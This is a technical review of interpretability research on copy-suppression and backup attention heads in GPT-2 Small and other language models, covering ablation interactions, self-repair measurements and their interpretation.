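Another limitation of CSPA is that it keeps the head's attention weights from the ordinary run and only filters the positions, so it doesn't test whether one could predict those weights from what the model is about to output. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a token.

In a harsher test, they recalculated the attention score for each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding row, and left the head's output-value part unchanged. If the head responds simply to how strongly the model predicts a token, that part of the residual stream should be enough. This version recovered only 25% of the effect, again measured by KL divergence.

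The worst failures often involved names and other capitalised words. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the reconstructed head did. The researchers then let the query include the unembedding rows of related tokens, and fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, this adds about 100,000 fitted numbers, although they evaluated the result on separate text. The adjusted version recovered 61%.

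The adjusted version still differed from the original model by a KL divergence of at least 0.1 in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction misses instances of copy suppression, rather than that the head does something unrelated. This is plausible, but the fitted constants make the 61% less informative, because they let the reconstruction match the head's tendency to attend to certain words without explaining it.

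The Mary and John sentences give a clue about what is missing. L10H7's preference for "Mary" depends mainly on what two Name Movers, L9H9 and L9H6, have written. The researchers split each Name Mover's output into the part along the row for the right name and the rest. The rest contributed slightly more to the preference, and they do not know what information it carries.

The part along the unembedding row does matter, since adding more of it from L9H9 to the negative heads' queries made those heads pay more attention to the right name. On ordinary text, the rest of the query tended to matter in the same places as this part, so L10H7 is unlikely to have a separate reason for attending to these tokens. The head may be best described as responding to the output of copying components, with the predicted token's unembedding row being only part of this signal.

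McDougall and colleagues write that they believed for a long time that the unembedding row was the main input, because they had run only experiments that made it look that way. The 95.72% result fits this belief. It shows that the unembedding row can direct the head's attention when it is the only thing in the query, but not that it is the main input when the query also contains the rest of the residual stream.

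### Useful on average, harmful nearly half the time

L10H7 lowers the model's average loss, but McDougall and colleagues found that it harmed almost as many individual completions as it helped.

L10H7 is not unusual in this respect, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. L8H10 and L9H5 have a harmful direct effect on most completions, although their average direct effect is beneficial. A head can be useful because it helps a lot in a few places, and L10H7 gets half of its benefit from 5% of its predictions.

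When the head suppresses a token, the same direct contribution can lower or raise the loss, depending only on which token comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "love" a probability of 50% and "war" 20%, and the head's direct contribution to the logit of "love" is −1. "Love" then falls to 27% and "war" rises to 29%. If the text continues with "war", the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.23. If it continues with "love", the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.31.

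So projection correctly showed that L10H7 writes against "Mary" in the indirect object task, and on ordinary text most of the head's effect on the loss comes through the direct path that projection measures. But a negative contribution to one task's answer does not show that the head harms the model.

Removing the head wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because removal and projection lead to the same conclusion on the indirect object task. Testing the head on ordinary text changes that conclusion, because only ordinary text includes the many cases where copying is wrong.

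### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues speculate about why training produces a head that specialises in lowering other components' predictions. Such heads might reduce overconfidence, cancel crude copying, or correct the bias towards immediate repetition that tied embeddings create.

The calibration results don't distinguish between the first two, since better calibration could be a by-product of cancelling bad copies. The published version also still contains the claim that the model becomes underconfident without L10H7's direct effect, which contradicts the plot showing that the head reduces overconfidence. The plot is probably right, because it fits the separate finding that the head spreads out the model's probabilities.

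L10H7's failure to suppress function words is compatible with all of the explanations, so it doesn't help to decide between them. Function words have shorter unembedding rows than the average token, so the model may predict them less confidently. These shorter rows also weaken the bias from tied embeddings. And seeing "of" once does little to predict whether it will appear again, so there is no reason for the model to learn to copy it in the first place.

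Tied embeddings cannot be the whole explanation, because negative heads also appear in models without them, such as the Pythia models. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in those models. The strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2, which all have tied embeddings. Tied embeddings may therefore strengthen negative heads without being necessary for them. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't necessary either.

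Copy-suppressing heads also appear in the larger models Llama-2 7B and 13B, but their direct contributions are much smaller. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression among them. Some heads in these models suppress copies on ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences, whereas L10H7 does both.

If the heads exist to cancel crude copying, they should form with the copying heads or after them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked heads in Pythia models through training. Name Movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy-suppressing heads appeared on the same timescale, though at varying speeds and strengths. Most saved copies of these models are about 2 billion tokens apart, so this range covers only about four of them, too few to show which kind of head came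 first.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that copying develops before suppression. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the wrong name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, "John", to the output. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80.

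Researchers tested whether these heads copied the name by replacing the information at its first mention with that of another name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, which would not have happened if they had raised the repeated name's score for some other reason.

At this point, L8H9, the head that later lowers "John" most effectively, put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John", and its direct contribution to that name was about −0.03. These figures were 85% and −1.34 a thousand steps later, and 93% and −6.22 by the end of training. In Pythia, unlike in GPT-2 Small, suppression helps with this task because it lowers the wrong name.

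Dahiya and Blondin also copied the fully trained L8H9's parameters into the model at step 2,000, changing nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. So early in training, the models were already producing something that a suppressing head could use, but did not yet have the head.

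The crude-copying explanation predicts this order. Throughout the bad period, when Pythia-160M was copying the wrong name in these sentences, its loss on general text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. This would make sense if crude copying is a useful first approximation that suppressing heads later correct.

But the overconfidence explanation also predicts that copying develops before suppression, because a model can't be overconfident about copied tokens before it learns to copy. Dahiya and Blondin also selected L8H9 for its effect on the name task and did not test whether it suppresses copies in ordinary text. They leave open why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once the model copies tokens, or the order may reflect the training data.

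Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. McDougall and colleagues propose checking whether the model was extremely confident in the wrong token on the text where a negative head lowers the loss most, while the head is still forming. If the head already helps with moderately confident copies, overconfidence is unlikely to be the main reason it forms. Dahiya and Blondin propose changing how copying develops, by altering the training data or intervening during training, and measuring whether suppression changes too.

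## Removing the copying heads and the negative heads, separately and together

On the Mary and John sentences, L10H7 attends to "Mary" mainly because the Name Movers are already predicting that name. Removing the Name Movers should therefore take away their support for "Mary" but also make the negative heads suppress "Mary" less. The logit difference should then fall by less than the Name Movers contribute to it.

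### Knocking out the Name Movers

Wang and colleagues saw this in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any copying heads, since most jobs in their circuit were each done by several heads. They mean-ablated all three Name Movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 out of 3.56.

They then repeated the path patching without the Name Movers to find the heads that now acted directly on the logits. Heads that had helped only a little became the main contributors. The negative heads lowered the logit difference less than before, and L10H7 now raised it. Its weights were the same in both runs, so the sign of its direct contribution to this task depends on the earlier heads' outputs.

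*MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for interpretability experiments, reports a similar result. Mean-ablating the three Name Movers raised the logit difference only slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Yet replacing one head's output at a time with its output on a corrupted prompt showed that the same three heads had the strongest supporting effects in the model, while L10H7 and L11H10 had the strongest opposing effects. Someone who saw only the single-head results would expect performance to fall sharply without the Name Movers, and someone who saw only the group ablation might conclude that they do nothing.

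The 5% probably refers to the full model, because the 26-head circuit lost more. In a table of removals from that circuit, Wang and colleagues list a logit difference of 2.26 without L9H9 and 1.91 without L9H9 and L10H0. Removing L9H6 as well raised it to 2.11, although L9H6 copies the right name and its removal should have lowered the logit difference further. L9H6 may have been the last Name Mover still drawing the negative heads' attention to "Mary", in which case removing it could have reduced suppression of the name more than it reduced copying. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the rise. The table also starts from 2.62 rather than the circuit's usual 3.10, so the changes between its rows are more informative than the absolute values.

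### The Backup Name Movers

Some heads that became important after the knockout were already in the circuit. Wang and colleagues chose the eight others that changed the logit difference by more than 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and named them Backup Name Mover Heads.

These heads share a name but behave differently. In the ordinary model, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like weak Name Movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 copies "John", the wrong answer, more than the correct name, while L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

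L9H0 and L9H7 cannot be backups in the strict sense. Heads in the same layer act independently, so neither can respond to the loss of L9H6 or L9H9. Nor can they respond to the loss of L10H0, which is one layer later. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which sets up an experiment that alters L9H6 and L9H9 by varying amounts, excludes L9H0 and L9H7 for this reason. These two heads may have helped before the knockout too, since Wang and colleagues selected heads by their effect after it, not by how much that effect had grown.

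Without the Name Movers, the backup heads matter as a group. After removing the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues removed six of the eight backup heads one after another, and the logit difference fell from 2.11 to 0.81. Removing L11H2, which normally shifts the output toward the wrong name, caused the largest single drop, 0.42.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout causes the compensation, because it trains a model to work with random parts missing. That might explain the backup heads, but it is a poor explanation for the change in the negative heads, since copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

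### Why the negative heads stop opposing the right name

McDougall and colleagues' 2023 explanation is that, without the Name Movers' signal, the negative heads attend almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John".

A head that lowers both names' logits equally has no effect on the logit difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head lowers a name's logit by 3 times the attention it gives that name. If it puts 70% of its attention on "Mary" and 10% on "John", it lowers "Mary" by 2.1 and "John" by 0.3, which reduces the logit difference by 1.8. If it puts 30% on each name, it lowers both logits by 0.9, so the logit difference doesn't change even though the head is suppressing both names.

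If L10H7 attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John", its contribution would be about zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it became positive. The second "John" may explain the difference, though neither group tested this. McDougall and colleagues compared attention to "Mary" with attention to the first "John" only, and a head that also attends to the second "John" would lower the logit of "John", the wrong name, more than that of "Mary".

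A head with a different attention pattern can produce the same change in output. In one of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that wrote less against the right name after they ablated the Name Movers. Unlike L10H7, this head already attended equally to the right name and the second mention of the wrong one before the ablation.

### The negative heads' share of self-repair

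To estimate how much of the compensation comes from the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the Name Movers. If x(c) is the contribution of component c in the ordinary run and y(c) its contribution in the ablated run, its share of self-repair is

share(c) = (y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i))

where the sum runs over all components after the Name Movers. By this measure, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of self-repair on this task. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of the 39% to copy suppression, because the two heads' preference for "Mary" depends almost entirely on the Name Movers.

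A head does not need to support the right name to have a large share. It only needs to become less harmful. The following numbers are invented:

| Later head | Before | After | Change | Share of self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 75% |
| Backup head | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.0 | 50% |
| Another head | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −25% |
| Total | −0.8 | 1.2 | +2.0 | 100% |

The negative head has the largest share even though it still contributes against the correct name after the ablation. The shares also depend on heads whose contributions fall, because those losses reduce the total in the denominator. The 39% is therefore the negative heads' share of a net change, not the fraction of the Name Movers' original contribution that the two heads restore.

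It is not entirely clear which heads the researchers removed to get this figure. The paper's text lists all three Name Movers, but the plot's caption lists only those in layer 9. The caption is more likely to be right, because the calculation treats L10H7 as later than the removed heads, and L10H7 is in the same layer as L10H0, the third Name Mover.

### Backup heads respond in the opposite way

Both kinds of head reduce the damage from a knockout, but their attention moves in opposite directions:

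| Head | Attention to "Mary" when the Name Movers predict it | Attention to "Mary" without the Name Movers | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More | Less | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Less | More | Raises its logit |

When the Name Movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly, so the Name Movers normally inhibit the backup heads.

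McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this contrast in the weights alone. For each pair of a Name Mover and a later head, they computed

M = Eᵀ · W_OVᵀ · W_QK · E

where E again holds the effective embeddings, W_OV is the Name Mover's output-value map, and W_QK combines the later head's query and key maps. Each entry gives the attention score that the later head would assign to one name if the Name Mover had just copied another. The diagonal entries cover the case where the two names are the same.

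They did this for the 141 names that GPT-2 encodes as single tokens, and ranked each diagonal entry against the others in its column. A median rank near 1 means that the later head favours the copied name, and one near 141 means that it avoids it. The negative heads tended to favour copied names, while the backup heads tended to avoid them. The test uses no prompts, so this contrast can't be a quirk of the Mary and John templates.

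### The signal is more than the name's own direction

The negative heads respond partly to how strongly the residual stream points along the unembedding row for "Mary", but other parts of the Name Movers' output also affect them. The backup heads hardly respond to the strength of the residual stream along that row at all.

McDougall and colleagues took the changes that ablation causes in the output of the Name Movers and L10H7, and edited them into the queries of later heads, once using only the part along the row for "Mary" and once using only the rest. They kept the normalisation divisor fixed. Leaving out the part along the row had little effect on most backup heads' contribution to the logit difference, so the cue that activates them must lie mostly in other directions.

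A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding more of L9H9's output along the row for "Mary" made the negative heads attend more to that name. If the backup heads responded to the same signal, this addition should have made them attend less, but it did not reliably do so.

Projecting a Name Mover's output onto the vocabulary therefore shows how strongly the head promotes "Mary", but not the part of the output that inhibits the backup heads or much of what directs the negative heads.

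### Removing each group and then both

If the negative heads mainly counteract the Name Movers, removing the negative heads should help a lot when the Name Movers are intact and only a little when the Name Movers have been removed. Erramilli tested this in the preprint *Mechanistic Tomography* (August 2026) by removing whole groups of heads from GPT-2 Small. The groups, all taken from earlier work, are the three Name Movers, the eight Backup Name Movers and the two negative heads.

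The main experiment used 128 pairs of names and four sentence frames, each with the names in both orders, which makes eight kinds of prompt. Erramilli measured the ordinary logit difference between the right and wrong names, and ran everything with both mean and zero ablation to see whether the results depended on what replaced the heads' outputs.

The averages came from ordinary prompts with the same template. Wang and colleagues had avoided such averages because they preserve information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that one name occurs twice. This is probably less of a problem here, since these heads mostly write names, and averaging over many names removes most of the information about any one of them.

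These are the ablation effects, where a negative number means that the removal raised the logit difference:

| Heads removed | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.304 | −0.115 |
| Negative heads | −2.270 | −2.335 |
| Both, if the effects simply added up | −1.966 | −2.450 |
| Both, as measured | −0.136 | −0.769 |
| Interaction | 1.830 | 1.681 |

Under mean ablation, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.270, while removing the Name Movers lowered it by 0.304. Removing both groups raised it by only 0.136, compared with the 1.966 expected if the two effects were independent. The gap of 1.830 is the interaction, with a 95% interval from 1.569 to 2.076.

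Removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.270 in the intact model, but by only 0.440 once the Name Movers were gone. About 81% of the negative heads' effect on this task therefore depended on the Name Movers (72% under zero ablation). The negative heads may still suppress "Mary" because other heads, including the backup heads, predict it.

The negative heads directly lower the correct name's logit even when no heads are removed, so this interaction is not the kind a backup head produces. Erramilli's experiment measures how much the groups depend on each other, and McDougall and colleagues provide the evidence that this dependence works through attention.

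The zero-ablation effect of −0.115, which follows from Erramilli's other figures, means that deleting the three heads that copy "Mary" made the model slightly better at choosing "Mary" over "John". *MURANO*, using mean ablation, also found a small rise, so neither the size nor the sign of this effect seems stable.

### Comparison with the backup heads

Researchers usually attribute the small effect of ablating the Name Movers to compensation by the backup heads. Erramilli's experiment reproduces that compensation. On the original template, removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463 and removing the backup heads lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate effects (0.813).

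The interaction with the negative heads is larger, however:

| Pair of groups | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers and negative heads | 1.830 | 1.681 |
| Name Movers and backup heads | 1.080 | 1.268 |
| Backup heads and negative heads | about 0.50 | 0.518 |

The order was the same for all eight kinds of prompt and both kinds of ablation. The interaction with the negative heads was larger than the interaction with the backup heads by 0.750 under mean ablation and 0.413 under zero ablation, and it remained larger when Erramilli left out any one of the sentence frames. There are only two negative heads and eight backup heads, and the average interaction per possible pair of heads is 6.8 times as large for the negative heads under mean ablation and 5.3 times as large under zero ablation. Individual pairs may differ from these averages.

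The positive interaction between the backup heads and the negative heads would make sense if the negative heads also suppress what the backup heads copy. This interaction is too small to change the overall conclusion.

The two studies count different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the 39% from 2023, which left most self-repair to heads other than the negative ones. McDougall and colleagues divided by the net change in all later components, many of which belong to neither of Erramilli's groups. They also probably removed only two of the three Name Movers, and used different prompts. In both studies, the negative heads account for a large part of the compensation and the backup heads for another part, but the exact split depends on the method.

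### Why a small ablation effect does not make the Name Movers unimportant

The Name Movers' ablation effect of 0.304 measures only how much worse the model does without them when all later heads can respond. Removing some of those later heads beforehand changes the effect a great deal.

Adding Erramilli's interactions to the Name Movers' own effect shows by how much. The last row also includes a three-way term, which is the three groups' joint effect minus their separate effects and pairwise interactions. This term is 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation.

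| Already removed | Effect of then removing the Name Movers (mean ablation) | (zero ablation) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Backup heads | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Negative heads | 2.13 | 1.57 |
| Both groups | 3.53 | 3.43 |

When neither group can respond, removing the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by about 3.5, more than eleven times their effect in the intact model under mean ablation. The two kinds of ablation give different results on whether the Name Movers help at all in the intact model, but they give nearly the same effect size when neither group can respond.

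The Name Movers' direct contribution can therefore be large even though their ordinary ablation effect is close to zero. Both numbers are correct. The direct contribution helps explain how GPT-2 Small usually arrives at "Mary", and the ablation effect shows whether it would still choose "Mary" without these three heads.

The size of the three-way term also shows that the pairwise interactions don't fully account for the results. How strongly the backup heads compensate depends somewhat on whether the negative heads are present, and vice versa. Erramilli therefore presents the results as a ranking of three interactions rather than a complete description of the circuit.

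*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing a single head in the same circuit. The usual way is to run the model on a normal sentence and replace the head's output with its output on a corrupted one. The reverse is to run the model on the corrupted sentence and restore the head's normal output. If a head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model, both tests would give the same number.

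The usual test gives the smaller number for the Name Mover L9H9, possibly in part because of the negative heads. If the corrupted sentence contains other names, L9H9 can still write "Mary" into it, but the negative heads have no earlier "Mary" to attend to and so cannot suppress the name in the usual way. The Backup Name Movers also look weaker in the usual test, because the experimenter removes them while the Name Movers are still working.

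Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the joint effect of removing several components is the sum of their separate effects plus a term for every combination of two or more. Three groups have only four such combinations, while the 26 heads of the full circuit have about 67 million. Removing heads in groups is therefore more practical, although researchers must choose the groups in advance.

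Their measurements also show that removing more heads can do less damage. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only those of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Without the circuit, the remaining heads must together push the output toward the wrong name, though none belongs to a group that researchers would call negative.

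### Predicting the effect of other removals

Removing whole groups is an extreme intervention, so Erramilli ran a second experiment to test whether the same interactions help predict the effect of removing an arbitrary set of these 13 heads. Erramilli measured 239 such sets on 256 pairs of names, and repeatedly fitted a formula to four fifths of the sets and tested it on the rest.

The simplest formula gave each group its own curve. It could learn, for example, that removing four backup heads does more than twice as much damage as removing two. It could not learn that the effect of removing a negative head depends on how many Name Movers are left. Erramilli then added a term for each pair of groups. For the Name Movers and the negative heads, the term is

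(n_P / 3) × (n_E / 2)

where n_P is the number of Name Movers removed and n_E the number of negative heads removed. It is 0 if one of the groups is intact and 1 if both are gone.

| Formula | R² on unseen sets | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| With Name Mover–backup term | 0.774 | 0.377 |
| With Name Mover–negative term | 0.887 | 0.259 |
| With backup–negative term | 0.754 | 0.386 |
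| With all three terms | 0.907 | 0.236 |

R² is the share of the variation between sets that the formula accounts for, and the average error is in logits. The term for the Name Movers and negative heads raised R² from 0.752 to 0.887, which is most of the gain from all three terms together. It improved the predictions in all 200 splits of the data. Giving each head its own effect, instead of treating all heads in a group alike, raised R² only to 0.759. So the simplest formula failed mainly because it left out the dependence between the Name Movers and the negative heads, rather than differences between individual heads.

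The backup heads added little here, even though they interacted clearly when whole groups were removed. Erramilli attributes this to the tested sets, which seldom came close to removing whole groups. A set has to remove many of the eight backup heads before the model runs out of replacements, whereas there are only two negative heads to remove.

The R² values depend on this mixture of sets. Erramilli deliberately included many sets with at least two Name Movers missing, because backup behaviour is easiest to see there. If most sets had left the Name Movers intact, the interaction would have explained less of the variance.

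This second experiment is also narrower than the first because it used a single sentence template and only mean ablation. It doesn't show that the formula would work for other sentences about two people, let alone for other tasks. *ObserverBench* (2026), a follow-up to Erramilli's paper, again finds the backup response, but it uses the same three groups and so doesn't independently check that choice. It also describes the negative heads as suppressing the competing name, but in GPT-2 Small they suppress the correct name, which is why removing them raises the logit difference.

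The terms count heads by group, so they don't show how the dependence divides between L10H7 and L11H10. The two heads may respond to different signals. Of the three Name Movers, L10H7 can respond only to the two in layer 9, while L11H10, in a later layer, can respond to all three and to L10H7.

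## Two suppressing heads in sequence, and self-repair on ordinary text

A copy-suppressing head lowers a token's logit because earlier components predict that token, so if another head lowers it first, the second head has less to suppress. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 comes one layer before L11H10, the other negative head in the name circuit. Without L10H7, the prediction of "love" after "All's fair in love and" is stronger when it reaches L11H10, which should then suppress it more. In their post about the project, McDougall and colleagues write that L11H10 also suppresses copies on ordinary text, though less than L10H7 does.

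### How one suppressor makes up for another

Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier components add 4 to a token's logit, and each of the two heads subtracts half of the logit it reads. L10H7's output can affect the prediction directly, through the final sum, or indirectly, through L11H10. Cutting these routes one at a time gives four cases:

| Where L10H7's output goes | L10H7 adds | L11H10 reads | L11H10 adds | Logit |
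|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sum and L11H10 (clean) | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| L11H10 only | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Final sum only | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Nowhere (head removed) | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

L10H7's direct effect is −2, its indirect effect is +1, and its total effect is −1. Projection therefore shows twice as much suppression as removal does. In the third case, both heads suppress the token at full strength, and its logit ends up lower than in the clean model.

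Wang and colleagues removed heads from their 26-head circuit, and the results fit this pattern. Removing L11H10 raised the logit difference by only 0.03 while L10H7 was present, but by 0.80 once L10H7 was gone. L10H7 is in an earlier layer, so it cannot have compensated for the loss of L11H10. The small increase suggests that L10H7 had left L11H10 little to suppress. In the full model, though, L11H10 still has a clearly negative direct effect, as measured by path patching.

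### Cutting only the indirect paths

McDougall and colleagues created the third case on OpenWebText. They mean-ablated L10H7's output where later components read it, but kept it in the final sum. In a second run, they did the same but let L11H10 receive L10H7's normal output.

The loss rose by about 0.0016 in the first run, about twice as much as in the second, so roughly 0.0008 of the rise depends on the path through L11H10. The higher average loss suggests that the extra suppression hurts predictions more than it helps, and that L11H10's response to L10H7 normally keeps the two heads from suppressing too much.

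Surprisingly, the KL divergence from the clean predictions was nearly the same in both runs. If L11H10 suppressed tokens much more in the first run, one would expect those predictions to move further from the clean ones. McDougall and colleagues don't explain this, but the definitions of the two metrics narrow down the possibilities:

average rise in loss = average KL + average of Σ (f(t) − p(t)) log(p(t)/q(t))

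Here f(t) is how often token t comes next in a given context, p(t) is the clean model's probability for it, and q(t) is its probability after the cut. If p matched f exactly, the last term would be zero and the loss would rise by the KL divergence. The KL divergence hardly differs between the runs, so nearly all of the first run's extra loss must come from the last term. The first run must therefore, on balance, take more probability away from tokens that the clean model already underestimates.

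It is unclear which tokens these are and why the model underestimates them. They may be tokens with low probabilities, which can change the loss a lot while barely affecting KL divergence. The extra suppression might also cancel some of the changes caused by the other cut paths, keeping KL divergence down. Measuring L11H10's attention and output in both runs would show how much more it suppresses, which the loss and KL divergence measure only indirectly. The 0.0008 is an average over all text, so a small share of predictions could account for most of it.

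### Self-repair is incomplete and noisy

Compensation between two negative heads is only one form of self-repair. To see how common self-repair is on ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual heads in GPT-2 Small and Medium, several Pythia models and Llama-7B, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. They used a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, for the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and less text for Llama-7B.

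Most heads contribute much to only a few predictions, so many of the averages cover just the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. On these tokens the head supports the right answer, so the averages measure how well a model compensates for losing a helpful head. They don't measure the effect of removing a head like L10H7 where it lowers the right token's logit.

In every model, for many of the later heads, removing the head lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct contribution. The compensation was usually incomplete, so the logit still fell somewhat on average.

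The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, later components compensated on average for the loss of L22H11 and L20H6. But across 5,000 tokens, the compensation ranged from far less than the head's contribution to more than that contribution. When it was more, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Another head, L20H14, had large direct contributions that barely predicted the effect of removing it.

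Subtracting a typical amount of self-repair from a head's direct contribution therefore does not reliably give its ablation effect on a particular prompt. Copy suppression could cause some of this variation, since it depends on whether the predicted token has already appeared in the text. Rushing and Nanda did not measure how much of the self-repair came from copy-suppressing heads.

### Self-repair from the final normalisation

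Some self-repair comes only from the final normalisation, whose divisor usually shrinks when a head is missing. Rushing and Nanda measured this for L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation, and all of them under zero ablation.

This rescaling also affects logit differences. If the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one, a gap of 10 between two tokens' logits grows by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda consider this nontrivial, because a direct contribution above 1 is large for a single head in many models.

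They estimated the overall size of this effect by adding up the changes in the direct contributions of later heads and MLP layers and attributing the rest of the self-repair to the normalisation. In many layers, the normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

This figure is only a rough guide, because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. The result would be 30% if the normalisation restored 30% of the contribution on every token, but also if it restored four times the contribution on three tokens out of ten and nothing on the rest. Without the limit, averages over all tokens were too extreme to interpret.

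Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe the same figure as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct contribution, but the two shares differ. If a head directly contributes 1 and the model restores 0.6, including 0.3 through the normalisation, then the normalisation restores 30% of the direct contribution but accounts for half of the self-repair.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Individual neurons can also stop counteracting a signal when the signal disappears. Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most. On many of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. A copy-suppressing head would behave the same way. The MLP layer as a whole, however, usually supported the correct token.

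A few neurons can have a large effect. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet a single one made up for at least 10% of L30H8's direct contribution in more than 40% of the cases studied. Different neurons compensated on different text. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

Rushing and Nanda give no overall figure for how much of self-repair comes from these neurons, and such a figure would be hard to interpret. In the layers they examined, about 40% of neurons changed their contributions slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled. The top few neurons can therefore contribute more than the layer's net compensation. For instance, if the top neurons add 0.8 and the rest together subtract 0.3, the net compensation is 0.5 and the top neurons' share is 160%.

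Other self-repair may come from components that do a head's job when it has not already been done. Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2 Small's Backup Name Movers the input that the Name Movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. They suggest that the Name Movers usually remove the signal that a name needs copying. They also report anecdotally that induction heads seem to get no such compensation, so it may be limited to certain tasks.

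### Removing whole layers

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a more regular pattern when they removed whole layers from their Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each removal, they summed the changes in the later layers' direct contributions to the model's top prediction and compared the total with the removed layer's own contribution.

For attention layers in the middle of the network, the later layers' response was closely related to the direct contribution lost. The relation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the lost contribution it restored, which was about 70% in the middle layers. Projection and ablation disagreed in the opposite direction for the earliest layers, which contributed almost nothing directly but had large effects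 when removed.

Both attention and MLP layers contributed to the compensation. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 support the top prediction more strongly. Late MLP layers often lowered the top prediction, and did so less when an attention layer that supported it was removed. MLP layers accounted for more of the response when the removed attention layer was deeper, and for nearly all of it when the attention in layer 23 was removed.

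These measurements can't separate backup heads from suppressing heads, because an attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions. That sum rises whether one head starts copying a token or another stops suppressing it. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for this kind of compensation. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was the reason for the backup heads.

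### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Training can change how much self-repair a head receives. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on sentences like the one about Mary and John and tracked self-repair for L9H9, a Name Mover. The self-repair grew roughly linearly during training, then changed abruptly. This result covers only one head and doesn't show whether suppressing heads or backup heads caused the growth.

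*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) does separate the two, and examines self-repair in Pythia, OPT and Llama models. In Pythia-410M, the researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression weakened, with almost none left after the tenth removal.

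They then left the retrieval heads in place but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The direct contribution of the copy-suppressing heads rose, as expected if the retrieval heads' output triggers the suppression. The direct contribution of the backup heads stayed about the same or fell slightly, although it had risen when the retrieval heads were removed entirely. The signal that activates the backup heads must therefore reach them at least partly through other components. This suggests that the two kinds of head respond to different signals, even though both reduce the damage from an ablation.

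*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair has a single explanation after all. Its main experiments use versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ask each model whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the signal that determines the answer. The researchers varied this signal gradually instead of removing it, and found that a later component's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

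E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when those neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. A component with a negative slope γ, which the researchers call a counterweight, contributes more as the signal weakens.

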